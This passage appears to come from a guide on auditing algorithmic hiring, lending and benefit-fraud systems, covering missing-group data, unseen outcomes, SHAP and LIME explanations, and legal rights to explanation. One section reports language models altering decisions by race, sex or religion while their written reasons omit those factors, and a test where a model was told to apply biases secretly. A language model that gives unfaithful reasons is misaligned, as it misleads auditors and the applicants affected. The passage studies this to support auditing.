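Weighting at least has a predictable error. McCartan and colleagues show that it understates the gap between two groups whenever one does worse than the other among people with the same surname, address and other recorded characteristics. In North Carolina, where voters state their race, weighting put the gap between Black and white voters in Democratic registration at 24.1 percentage points, when it was actually 54.6. Their own method estimated 48.5. It assumes that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race who live in the same place and share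 the other recorded characteristics. An auditor should not rely on that assumption if reviewers can see applicants' names and may be reacting to them.

Reporting a range is often more honest than reporting a single estimate. The US tax authority, the IRS, does not record race, so Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, inferred it for about 148 million tax returns. They estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. An existing method with weaker assumptions gave a range so wide that it could not show which group the IRS audited more. They checked the assumptions behind their narrower range on a subset of people whose self-reported race was in other government records. A lender could do a similar check with applicants who volunteer their race.

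### The best and worst case

An auditor can also calculate how much records with no group listed could change the result, without guessing anyone's race. Suppose an employer selected 200 of 400 applicants from group X and 90 of 200 from group Y, which gives Y an impact ratio of 0.90. The employer also selected half of the applicants who gave no group. In the worst case for Y, all the selected applicants with no group listed belong to X and all the rejected ones belong to Y, and the best case is the reverse.

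| Applicants with no group on record | Worst case for Y (Y's rate ÷ X's) | Best case for Y (Y's rate ÷ X's) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 90/210 ÷ 210/410 = 0.84 | 100/210 ÷ 200/410 = 0.98 |
| 100 | 90/250 ÷ 250/450 = 0.65 | 140/250 ÷ 200/450 = 1.26 |

With 20 applicants of unknown group, the employer meets the four-fifths rule however they divide between X and Y. With 100, the auditor can't tell which group is worse off, and in the best case for Y, X fails the rule with a ratio of 0.79. These ranges allow only for the missing records, so the auditor still has to add the uncertainty from a small sample.

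### What 116 hiring audits left out

Published audits seldom include such a calculation. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every bias audit they could find under New York City's Local Law 144 from July 2023 to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. Race or sex was missing for some applicants in 83% of the audits, and for most applicants in several of them.

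As published, 53% of the audits already contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues then calculated how low each ratio could go. If x applicants have no group on record, a group's selection rate could be as low as

selected from the group ÷ (applicants from the group + x)

which assumes that all x belong to that group and the tool rejected every one of them. On this assumption, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. If the unknown applicants divide between the groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the figure is 28%. Neither number is an estimate of how many tools break the rule. The 70% in particular comes from testing each group separately, and the unknown applicants cannot all belong to every group at once. The result shows that the published ratios are weak evidence of compliance. An internal auditor can narrow the range, because the employer knows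 how many of the unknown applicants it selected.

Some audits used "test data" instead of data from real applicants. The law permits this when there are too few real records for a statistically significant result, and 16% of the reports did it. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores will make any tool appear to treat groups roughly equally, because they don't depend on the tool. Another audit's test data produced the same selection rate for every group.

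An auditor may pool records from several employers and kinds of job, so an employer can publish an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. Readers often could not tell whether this had happened. Audits of tools from the vendor HireVue, posted by companies including JetBlue and Pfizer, seemed to share results from the same underlying analysis. In 62% of the audits, Gerchick and colleagues could not find out which job the tool was for. Pooling can hide disparities in particular jobs, as the pymetrics study showed.

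### Searching for disadvantaged clusters

The Dutch student-finance agency, DUO, pays a grant to students who live away from their parents. From 2012 to 2023 it used a simple formula to decide whom to check for false claims. The formula gave more points to students who were younger, in vocational education or living near their parents. Staff then went through the students in order of score and chose whom to visit at home. The formula did not use ethnicity, and DUO had no data on students' ethnicity.

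After journalists reported that students with a migration background were over-represented in the checks, DUO commissioned an audit from the Dutch foundation Algorithm Audit. Statistics Netherlands supplied totals by country of origin for each step, rounded to the nearest ten. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) reports that in 2014 the formula rated students of non-European background as high-risk 2.0 times as often as students of Dutch origin, and staff picked them for a home visit 6.2 times as often.

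The staff's choices made the disparity worse. Among students the formula had rated high-risk, those of non-European background were 5.5 times as likely to be chosen as those of Dutch origin. Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced. It suggests that work instructions, such as one that excluded student housing from visits, may have contributed, but it did not investigate the cause. In 2024 the Dutch government apologised for indirect discrimination and announced €61 million in compensation.

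Holstege and colleagues tested whether a clustering tool could have found the problem without any data on origin. The bias metric was whether the formula rated a student high-risk. The tool starts with all students in one cluster, then repeatedly splits the cluster in which this metric varies most into two groups of similar students. It stops when the clusters reach a minimum size. A method that searches for differences will find some by chance, so the researchers built the clusters with 80% of the students and tested the differences on the other 20%, with a Bonferroni correction.

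| Typical students in the cluster | Number | Rated high-risk | Estimated non-European background |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vocational, living near their parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |
| Higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| University only | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |

The clusters rank in the same order on both measures, but the last column came from Statistics Netherlands, not from the tool. Without that column, an auditor would have learned only what anyone could have read in DUO's formula, that it targeted vocational students who lived near their parents. The formula had only 160 possible input combinations, so a plain table would have been enough. The tool is likely to be more useful for a model with dozens of inputs, or for a vendor's closed model, where nobody can read the rules. Even then, someone who knows the population has to recognise which protected group a cluster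 might represent, and the tool will miss a group whose members are spread evenly across the clusters.

Algorithm Audit could not establish whether students of non-European background misused the grant more often. DUO knew whether a student had misused the grant only if it had checked that student, and its random sample was too small.

### Outcomes the lender cannot see

This is the selective labels problem, which the lender example has so far ignored. DUO and the IRS learn outcomes only for the people they investigate, just as a lender learns them only for the applicants it approves. In practice, the example lender's records would look like this:

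| | Approved, repaid | Approved, defaulted | Refused, would have repaid | Refused, would have defaulted | All refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group A | 4,050 | 450 | ? | ? | 1,500 |
| Group B | 1,800 | 200 | ? | ? | 2,000 |

An auditor can calculate the selection rates, 75% and 50%, from only the numbers of approvals and applicants. Calculating precision, 90% in both groups, takes only the approved loans, once they have had time to default. The true positive rate also depends on the third column, and the false positive rate on the fourth.

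The lender cannot check equal opportunity because it does not know how many refused applicants would have repaid. If every refused applicant in group A would have repaid, the group's true positive rate is 4,050/5,550 = 73%, and if none would have, it is 100%. The range for group B is 47% to 100%, so either group could be worse off. An auditor who drops the refused applicants from the data will calculate a true positive rate of 100% for both groups, because everyone left was approved.

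### Ways to recover the missing outcomes

The most reliable remedy is to approve a few randomly chosen applicants whom the system would refuse. Suppose the lender approves one in ten of them, which is 150 people in group A and 200 in group B. If 75 repay in group A and 60 in group B, the auditor can estimate that 750 and 600 of all refused applicants would have repaid. The estimated true positive rates are then 84% and 75%, with 95% confidence intervals of roughly 82–87% and 71–79%, which are narrow enough to establish a gap.

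This assumes that the choice is random, with no underwriter removing the worst cases, and that these borrowers get the same loan terms as other approved applicants. The experiment is also expensive. The 350 loans would produce 215 defaults. If each default costs four times what a repaid loan earns, the experiment uses up more than a fifth of the lender's profit from the 10,000 applicants. The lender can reduce the cost by sampling more heavily just below the threshold, provided it records each person's chance of approval and weights the results accordingly. Some borrowers will also get into debt they can't repay, so the lender needs to decide in advance how much harm it will accept.

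Random checks are easier to justify for an inspection agency. The IRS audits a random sample of taxpayers every year for research, and Elzayn and colleagues used nearly 72,000 of these audits. They found that among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers, the IRS audited Black claimants more often than other claimants who had underreported their tax by similar amounts.

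A lender that will not approve anyone at random can compare its lenient and strict underwriters. Suppose two underwriters each decide on 1,000 similar applicants from group B. The strict one approves 500, of whom 450 repay. The lenient one approves 600, of whom 500 repay. The extra 100 approvals include 50 more good payers, so about half of the applicants on whom the two would disagree are good payers. The comparison is valid only if cases reach the underwriters at random and the lenient underwriter would approve everyone the strict one would. If the two look for different qualities, the extra 100 are not a clearly defined group. The method also provides no information about applicants whom every underwriter refuses or whom a filter rejects before underwriting.

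Auditors can also use outside data, such as credit bureau records showing that a refused applicant borrowed elsewhere and repaid. They then have to assume that the applicant would have handled the lender's own loan the same way, and that refused applicants who found another loan resemble those who did not. The second assumption is doubtful, because another lender chose which applicants to approve. Suppose 800 of the 2,000 refused applicants in group B borrowed elsewhere and 45% of them repaid, while only 20% of the other 1,200 would have repaid a loan. Then 600 would have repaid in total, as in the original example. An auditor who applied the 45% rate to all 2,000 would count 900, and would put the true positive rate at 67% instead of 75%.

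### When the outcome measures the wrong thing

Complete outcome data does not help if the system predicts the wrong outcome. The best-known case is a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care, which Obermeyer and colleagues examined in *Science* in 2019. It predicted each patient's costs as a stand-in for their need for care. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, recount that the health system had spent less on Black patients than on white patients with comparable illnesses, so Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Selecting patients by need would have raised the Black share of those chosen for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

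The usual bias metrics could easily miss this. If the auditor counts high-cost patients as the ones who deserve help, the model may be well calibrated and have equal error rates, because every metric is calculated as if the target were correct. To test the target, the auditor needs to compare groups with the same score on a second measure closer to the purpose of the decision, such as the number of chronic illnesses. Ragnedda and Ruiu argue that auditors should also ask who chose the objective, what alternatives they considered and why the stand-in represents the real goal.

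Sometimes no target is clearly correct. The IRS says its main programme for auditing people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit looks for overclaimed credits. In simulations by Elzayn and colleagues, that target led to more audits of Black claimants than of others. Targeting total unpaid tax reversed the disparity, because the largest sums came from people who hid business income, and they were disproportionately non-Black. The second target would recover more money overall, but each audit would cost more. An internal auditor can measure these consequences, but management or the legislature has to choose the target.

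The same check applies to hiring and lending. The target of the pymetrics models is resemblance to current employees, which is not the same as doing the job well. One of Earnest's models allegedly aimed in part to reproduce the company's past decisions, which are also not the same as repayment.

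## Explanation methods and how to test whether they are true to the model

An auditor needs to know why a model gave a particular applicant a particular score, even when the model predicts the right thing. Staff at Earnest, the student lender, allegedly had to work out the reasons themselves. Software can produce reasons automatically, but they may be false too. An explanation has high fidelity if it closely matches what the model computes. An auditor has to test fidelity because a false explanation can look as plausible as a true one.

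### What each method computes

Some models are simple enough that an auditor can work through their steps by hand and needs no separate explanation. A scorecard adds up points for each input, and a decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether income is above $40,000, until it reaches a decision. *A three-Level Framework for LLM-Enhanced eXplainable AI* (2025) uses a decision tree as its example of a model that is transparent by design.

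Other models combine hundreds of trees or millions of numerical weights. Most explanation methods for these models change the inputs and record how the score changes. Suppose a lender approves applicants who score at least 0.60, and its model uses only income and debt. An applicant who earns $50,000 and owes $30,000 scores 0.45, so the lender refuses the loan. The table shows how the model scores some other combinations.

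| | Debt $30,000 (this applicant) | Debt $15,000 (average applicant) | Debt $24,000 (average approved applicant) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income $50,000 (this applicant) | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Income $40,000 (average applicant) | 0.40 | 0.50 | |
| Income $65,000 (average approved applicant) | 0.65 | | 0.80 |

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), uses a simple model to approximate how a complex one scores applications similar to a given applicant's. It makes many slightly altered copies of the application and runs the complex model on each. It then fits a linear formula with only a few inputs to the scores, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The formula's coefficients are the explanation. For this applicant, LIME might report that each extra $1,000 of income adds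 0.010 to the score and each extra $1,000 of debt subtracts 0.017. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) points out that the random sampling makes these numbers uncertain. They also depend on how much the copies are allowed to differ from the original.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the inputs, and they divide the gap between the applicant's score and a baseline score. For any set of inputs S, let v(S) be the model's score when it receives the applicant's own values for the inputs in S and baseline values for the rest. If there are d inputs and |S| of them are in S, the Shapley value of input i is

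φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum covers every set S that does not contain i. The last bracket is the change in the score when i joins the inputs already in S. The factorials average that change over every order in which the inputs could join.

With two inputs there are only two orders, so each change has a weight of one half. If the baseline is the average applicant, the model's score is 0.50 with neither input known, 0.70 with income alone, 0.40 with debt alone and 0.45 with both. The Shapley values are

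income: ½ × [(0.70 − 0.50) + (0.45 − 0.40)] = +0.125

debt: ½ × [(0.40 − 0.50) + (0.45 − 0.70)] = −0.175

The Shapley values add up to −0.05, the gap between 0.45 and 0.50. The main reason for the refusal is debt. The number of sets of inputs doubles with each extra input and passes a million at 20 inputs. SHAP, the usual software, therefore generally estimates the values from a sample of the sets.

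A counterfactual search looks for the smallest change that would reverse the decision, which here means the altered application x′ closest to the original x that scores at least 0.60. If the score changes linearly between the values in the table, the applicant would get the loan by owing $21,000 instead of $30,000, or by earning about $61,000 instead of $50,000. Which change counts as smaller depends on how the search weights a dollar of debt against a dollar of income.

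### How the baseline changes the main reason

If the baseline is the average approved applicant, the score is 0.80 with neither input known, 0.55 with only income known and 0.65 with only debt known.

income: ½ × [(0.55 − 0.80) + (0.45 − 0.65)] = −0.225

debt: ½ × [(0.65 − 0.80) + (0.45 − 0.55)] = −0.125

Income becomes the main reason for the refusal when the applicant is compared with the average approved applicant instead of the average applicant, although the model and the applicant are the same. The applicant earns more than the average applicant but less than the average approved one, so income counts for them in the first comparison and against them in the second. Both calculations are correct, but one explains why this person scored below the average applicant, and the other explains why they scored below the average approved applicant.

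*Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) recommends choosing baseline data to suit the question, but many users just take a sample of the training data. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) warns that the baseline heavily influences the results and that it can be unclear how to choose one. An auditor should find out which baseline the software uses and whether anyone chose it deliberately.

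Two versions of SHAP handle correlated inputs differently. The marginal version fills in unknown inputs from random people in the data, which can create unlikely applicants, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of credit history. The conditional version draws on people who resemble the applicant in the known inputs. This avoids odd combinations, but it can attribute part of the score to an input that the model never uses. If postcode predicts income, knowing the postcode changes the expected score even when the model reads only income. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier proofs that the conditional version can give large values to completely irrelevant inputs. An auditor who wants to know whether a model uses postcode should therefore avoid the conditional version.

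### Comparing the explanation with the model

To test LIME's fidelity, the auditor generates new variants of the application and compares the formula's predictions with the model's scores. If the applicant owed $15,000, the formula would predict 0.45 + 15 × 0.017 = 0.705, very close to the model's 0.70. If the applicant also earned only $40,000, the formula would predict 0.605, which means approval, while the model's score would be 0.50, which means refusal. Auditors usually measure fidelity by the average error, or by the share of variants on which the formula and the model lead to the same decision.

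A high share of matches can be misleading. If the model refuses 95% of the variants, a formula that refuses all of them will match it 95% of the time. A formula can also match the model's scores while using the wrong inputs, such as postcode where the model uses income.

The Shapley method forces its values to add up to the right total, so a correct total proves little about whether they are true to the model. A counterfactual is much easier to check. The auditor enters the changed application and sees whether the decision changes. The application should go through the whole decision system, since a knockout rule may still reject someone whose score is now high enough. If the decision changes, the test shows that the counterfactual works, but not that it is the smallest or only change that would.

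### Removing the inputs that supposedly mattered

If an input drove the decision, removing it should change the score. The auditor replaces inputs with baseline values one at a time, starting with the one the explanation ranks highest, and records how quickly the output changes. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) measured how fast the model became uncertain as inputs were removed, and ran the test in reverse by adding them back.

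Both explanations of the refused applicant pass the removal test. With the average applicant as the baseline, replacing debt raises the score from 0.45 to 0.70 and replacing income lowers it to 0.40, which confirms the explanation that debt was the problem. With the average approved applicant as the baseline, replacing income raises the score to 0.65 and replacing debt raises it only to 0.55, which confirms the explanation that income was the problem. The test itself needs a baseline, so it can't show which baseline is appropriate.

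Researchers can avoid artificial applicants by retraining the model without the inputs an explanation ranks as important and measuring how much accuracy falls. But this tests a different model, which may learn nearly the same thing from job title when income is missing. Income will then look unimportant even if the original model relied on it. The auditor also needs the training data, which a vendor may not share.

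Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared eight versions of Shapley values on five datasets, and no version was best on every measure. Good scores on technical tests also did not predict which explanations people found clear. The researchers, several of whom work for the fraud-detection company Feedzai, recommend using such tests for debugging, but not as evidence that an explanation helps its readers.

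### Small changes and repeated runs

An explanation should not change completely because an applicant earns $50,100 instead of $50,000. The auditor makes a tiny change ε to the inputs and divides the change in the explanation by the change in the score:

‖φ(x + ε) − φ(x)‖ / (|f(x + ε) − f(x)| + δ)

Here f is the model, φ is the list of feature attributions, and δ is a small number that prevents division by zero. A low result means the explanation is stable. But a program that gave everyone the same reason would be perfectly stable, so this test is useful only alongside a fidelity test.

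An even simpler test is to rerun the explanation method on the same model and the same person and check whether the explanation changes. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this with SHAP, drawing a new random sample of 100 baseline records for each run. For one refused applicant in a German credit dataset, the first run gave the main reasons as the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration. The second gave three different ones: savings, checking account status and credit history.

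That applicant was unusual for the dataset. With the same type of neural network, the leading input stayed first in about 96–97% of runs on the German data and on a small diabetes dataset. On a credit dataset of 45,000 people, it did so in only 70% of runs, and two runs had different leading inputs 42.9% of the time. A better sampling method reduced that rate of disagreement to 32%. The instability was easy to miss because the attributions themselves changed very little. When several inputs have similar attributions, a small change is enough to reorder them.

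Some remedies make the output more consistent without making it more accurate. Replacing the baseline sample with a few typical profiles greatly reduced the variation between runs, but on the large credit dataset the top three inputs then often differed from those calculated with all the training data. Fixing the software's random seed only hides the variation, because the software then draws the same sample every time. An auditor can rerun a sample of real explanations five times and report how often the main reason stays the same. Rerunning every case may be impractical, since Hwang and colleagues needed about a day on one graphics processor to explain the results for 9,000 people.

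### Comparing methods

The auditor can also run several methods on the same decision and compare the explanations. A common measure is feature agreement, the share of the top k inputs that two explanations have in common. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) compared LIME, SHAP and four methods that use the model's gradient (how fast its output changes with each input). For a neural network trained on seven inputs from the COMPAS data on criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in broadly opposite orders for several defendants. Disagreement was generally worse on the German credit data, which has 20 inputs.

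Agreement figures need to be compared with the agreement expected by chance. If two methods each picked five of seven inputs at random, on average 71% of their picks would match, and never fewer than 60%. High agreement is also weak evidence that either method is right, because related methods can make the same mistake. Two methods may also disagree because they measure different things, as the two baselines did.

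People have no reliable way to resolve such conflicts. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had run into disagreements. In 86% of responses to a separate survey question about how to settle them, participants either described an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they had no answer. A lender that chooses a method after seeing the results can pick whichever reason suits it, so the auditor should check that the lender fixed the method, the baseline and the settings in advance.

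### Planting a known reason

An auditor rarely knows what drives a real model's decisions, but can build a test model for which this is known. For example, the auditor could train a copy of the lender's model on records altered so that everyone with a loan term over 60 months was refused, and test directly that the copy has learned the rule. The explanation method should then rank loan term first for the people this rule affects, and the auditor can measure how often it does. The auditor can also add an input that the model ignores, such as a random number, and check that the method gives it no weight.

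Failing this test is strong evidence against a method, but passing is weaker evidence for it, because one planted rule is much simpler than the combinations a real model learns. The test is also reliable only if nobody has tampered with the system, since people who want to hide what a model actually relies on can make its explanations mislead an auditor.

### What an attribution cannot reveal

A negative attribution for income does not reliably show that a higher income would have helped the applicant, although people often read it that way. Bilodeau and colleagues proved this for attribution methods with two properties, both of which SHAP has. First, the attributions add up to the gap between the applicant's score and the baseline score. Second, if the model is a sum of separate effects, one for each input, then each input's attribution depends only on its own effect.

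For a sufficiently flexible class of models, including ordinary neural networks, no rule for reading such attributions is guaranteed to beat random guessing about how the score responds to changes near the applicant. For example, if income is a model's only input, income's Shapley value is the applicant's score minus the baseline score. If these scores are 0.45 and 0.50, the value is −0.05, whether a small raise would increase the score or reduce it. This is because the baseline income may be far from the applicant's, and the score can vary in almost any way between the two.

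The theorem covers the worst case, and explanation methods may work better on real models. For a linear model, every common method gives the right answer. But in experiments with neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets, SHAP performed close to random guessing in almost every case. LIME and gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but nobody could have known in advance when they would.

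Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that auditors decide exactly what they want to know and then query the model directly. An auditor can enter higher incomes to find out whether a higher income would have changed a decision. More general questions take more queries. In one example with ten inputs, about 20,000 queries would detect over 90% of cases in which a 5% change in the inputs moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms. This assumes a limit on how steeply the score can change. A typical credit model can run that many queries quickly, so an internal auditor with access to the model has little reason to infer its behaviour from attributions.

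*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proved another limit, which arises when models are retrained. When two inputs carry much the same information, equally accurate models can rely on either one. A ranking of inputs by importance therefore cannot stay the same across these models unless it is wrong for some of them or declares a tie. The researchers found rankings that were unstable in this way in 68% of 77 public datasets. In their example, either income or debt-to-income ratio can rank first, depending on the random seed used in training.

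They argue that a lender's stated reasons would then be random, but this goes too far, because a new reason may be true if the new model relies on debt where the old one relied on income. They propose averaging the attributions of at least 25 retrained models, which gives a stable ranking but may not describe the model that refused the applicant. The result matters more for an auditor who wants to know whether a lender's models generally rely on a stand-in for race, since a finding from one model may not hold for the next.

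### When a language model writes the reason

Some decision systems now give the whole file to a language model, which recommends a decision and writes a reason for it. The reason is also generated text, and may not describe how the model reached the decision. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) defines a reason as faithful if it mentions a factor when, and only when, that factor changed the decision. An auditor can test reasons against this definition.

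Suppose an auditor submits 1,000 résumés twice, changing only the name to suggest a different race. The model recommends 45 people for interview only under the first name and 20 only under the second, so the selection rates differ by 2.5 percentage points. Only the 65 résumés whose decisions changed count toward the test statistic, z = (45 − 20)/√(45 + 20) = 3.1, which is well outside the usual limits of ±1.96. If the auditor had instead compared two separate groups of 1,000 people, the same gap around a selection rate of 50% would have given a z of only 1.1.

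The auditor then reads the reasons given in the 65 cases to see whether any mention race. Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so some of these decisions may have changed at random. Random changes should go both ways about equally often, so as many as 40 of the 65 may have nothing to do with the name, and in those cases a reason that leaves out race may be accurate. The auditor can estimate how often decisions change at random by submitting some identical résumés twice.

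Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, ran this kind of experiment, varying only the candidate's apparent race or sex and telling the models not to discriminate. With short, simple prompts, the gaps in interview rates were small. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10%, the gaps reached up to 12 percentage points and consistently favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. None of the models' stated reasons that the researchers checked mentioned race or sex, including those for 63 résumés they examined more closely, on which Claude Sonnet 4 had changed its decision.

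An auditor should test with the deployer's real prompt, since a simplified one may hide the problem. The direction of the bias may also vary. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) cites an earlier study in which seven of ten models were biased against men in at least one industry, but it also notes a contrasting result and suggests that the wording of the task may matter.

Auditors may not think to test every factor that matters. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the search for such factors. One language model reads a few files and suggests factors that might influence decisions. Another creates two versions of each file, one with the factor and one without. The program then flags factors that shift decisions but appear as a justification in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

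Researchers tested seven language models on hiring, loans and university admissions. In hiring, five models favoured women and five favoured people with Black-sounding names, mostly by 3 to 5 percentage points, and their explanations usually did not mention this. In the loan task, two models favoured applications written in a formal tone, a bias few auditors would think to check for. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 points more often than otherwise identical applicants from majority ones, but its explanations cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. In one pair of applications, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as too high in one and acceptable in the other.

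To check the method, the researchers instructed a model to secretly apply particular biases, and the program detected 34 of 40. But a third of the effects it reported in the main tests have confidence intervals that include zero. The program also treats a factor as disclosed even if the model mentions it only to dismiss it. Grok 4.1 Fast often mentioned demographic details and called them irrelevant to a loan. The program would miss a model that did this but used them anyway. Newer models have replaced most of those in the study, so an auditor should repeat the test on the current model rather than rely on these figures.

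Explanations can also omit influential factors other than race and sex. In a medical example in *Walk the Talk?* (2025), the patient's mental state on arrival had about three times as much effect on Claude's decisions as any other factor, yet Claude's explanations never mentioned it. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length were generally more faithful but still gave some unfaithful accounts.

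*Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) compares written reasons with SHAP values. It treats the reasons as unverified claims and a mismatch as a warning sign. This is sensible as long as the auditor remembers that the SHAP values may be wrong instead.

Asking the language model for a counterfactual is safer, because the auditor can enter the suggested change and see whether it alters the decision. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) found that models tended to suggest either changes so large that they were bound to work or small ones that often failed. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models are better at suggesting counterfactuals, although some prompts made the answers more convincing but less faithful.

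Written reasons still have some value, since people who read them in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) were better at predicting what the model would do in altered cases. But a reason that is informative about most cases can still leave out the factor that decided a particular one.

### Should important decisions use only models that people can read?

Cynthia Rudin argued in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019 that organisations should stop explaining black-box models in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. She reasoned that an explanation that matched a model perfectly would be the model itself, so any simpler explanation must be wrong for some people. She added that on tables of meaningful data, such as credit records, interpretable models often predict about as well as complex ones.

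The usual reply is that complex models can be more accurate, and Krishna and colleagues say this is often true of deep neural networks. Accuracy benefits applicants as well as lenders. The example lender with two groups could satisfy both equal opportunity and predictive parity only with a better model. Scorecards also cannot process the text of a reference letter or a medical note.

A readable model is not necessarily a good one. Earnest's original scorecard included the Cohort Default Rate, even though anyone who read the scorecard could have seen it. When two inputs are strongly correlated, some simple models keep one and drop the other more or less by chance, so even a short list of inputs can mislead readers about what predicts repayment. Krishna and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a supposedly interpretable model made people worse at noticing its mistakes.

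For decisions based on tables of data, Rudin's position seems the better default, because it is easy to measure the accuracy a complex model is claimed to add. The auditor can ask whether the developers trained a readable model on the same data and how many more people the complex one judged correctly. If nobody made the comparison, the organisation has accepted the difficulties of explaining a complex model without knowing how much accuracy it gains.

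## Explanations given to the people affected

Rejected applicants usually have only a letter to explain the refusal and cannot rerun the model to check it, as an auditor can. They depend on the letter being true and on what the law lets them demand.

### What a US lender must state

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender to give the specific, principal reasons for refusing credit. The lender cannot simply state that the applicant failed to reach the required score. Under the regulation's official commentary, the reasons must be the factors that actually counted in the decision, even if the applicant would not see how they relate to creditworthiness. According to the commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant, and the lender may name a factor, such as "length of residence", without explaining how it counted.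 Disputes over trade secrets are therefore rare.

A lender that rejects an applicant using a scoring system may choose which reasons to give by comparing the applicant with all applicants or with those who only just passed. The choice of comparison group can change the main reason, so two lenders with the same model could both comply with the rules while sending the same person different letters.

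On 12 May 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) withdrew two circulars on the reasons lenders must give when they use complex models (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). The first, from 2022, told lenders that using complex algorithms, including machine learning, did not excuse them from giving reasons (Krieg DeVault, *CFPB Withdraws 67 Guidance Documents*). The second, from 2023, dealt with lenders that ticked the nearest reason on a sample form. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, Regulation B and its commentary did not change. NCLC (2025), a consumer-law organisation, explains how lawyers can still use the withdrawn documents in court. Two months after the withdrawal, Massachusetts relied on the Act and Regulation B in its settlement with the student lender Earnest, so auditors should keep testing notices against the same standard.

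### What European courts accept as an explanation

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a fully automated decision that significantly affects them. The leading case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her a bad risk. When she asked why, the agency replied that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and sent her a score that suggested her credit standing was very good. An Austrian court saw clear signs that this information was false.

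An expert appointed by that court wanted the agency to disclose its formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer. The Court of Justice held instead that she has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, in a form she can understand, including which of her data the agency used. Neither a formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The agency must explain the system however complex it is. The Court suggested that a counterfactual explanation, which describes how far different data would have changed the result, could be enough.

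The Court also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied people access to information if it would reveal a trade secret. A company that claims secrecy must give the material to the regulator or a court, which decides case by case how much the person may see. This protects the company's formula but leaves the applicant with a short explanation that she cannot easily verify. An internal auditor can check the explanation before the company sends it, and a regulator can check it after a complaint.

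National courts have applied the right unevenly. In April 2025, a regional court in Bavaria, LG München II (2025), declined to order an explanation because it found no automated decision, and accepted the credit agency's claim that it could keep its algorithm secret. Later that month, another Bavarian regional court, LG Bayreuth (2025), required an agency to explain which inputs affected a score, how, and with what weight, and held that trade secrecy did not prevent this.

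In November 2025 a court in Wiesbaden ruled that SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, must explain a loan applicant's score in more detail, according to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*. SCHUFA had scored the applicant for a €5,000 loan at 85.96%, which the bank classed as high risk, and had answered questions with a general list of the kinds of data it uses. Under the ruling, SCHUFA must rank the factors by their influence on this score, say how changing them would alter it, and explain why 85.96% counted as high risk. SCHUFA may keep its formulas and comparison groups secret, and it can appeal.

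The right also depends on a decision having been made. In June 2026 Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), annulled a ruling against a credit agency because the lower court had not established that anyone used the score to make a specific decision about the complainant. The lower court had found only that a mail-order company looked up the score in 2019 and could have refused a payment method automatically. A deployer can settle such a dispute quickly if its decision log records what happened after each score.

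Regulators have started to fine companies for vague answers. Hamburg's data protection commissioner (HmbBfDI) fined a financial company €492,000 for failing to explain automated credit-card refusals to several customers with good credit (HmbBfDI, *Zwischenbilanz 2025*, 2025). The commissioner's annual report, *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2025*, adds that the answers were too general for customers to follow the decisions. The company should have told each customer, on request, which factors decided their case. It worked with the regulator on new wording that applicants could understand and that did not reveal legitimate secrets, and this cooperation considerably reduced the fine. In 2023, Berlin's regulator had fined Deutsche Kreditbank €300,000 over a similar refusal, according to Enforcement Tracker, a database of GDPR penalties.

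### Article 86 of the AI Act

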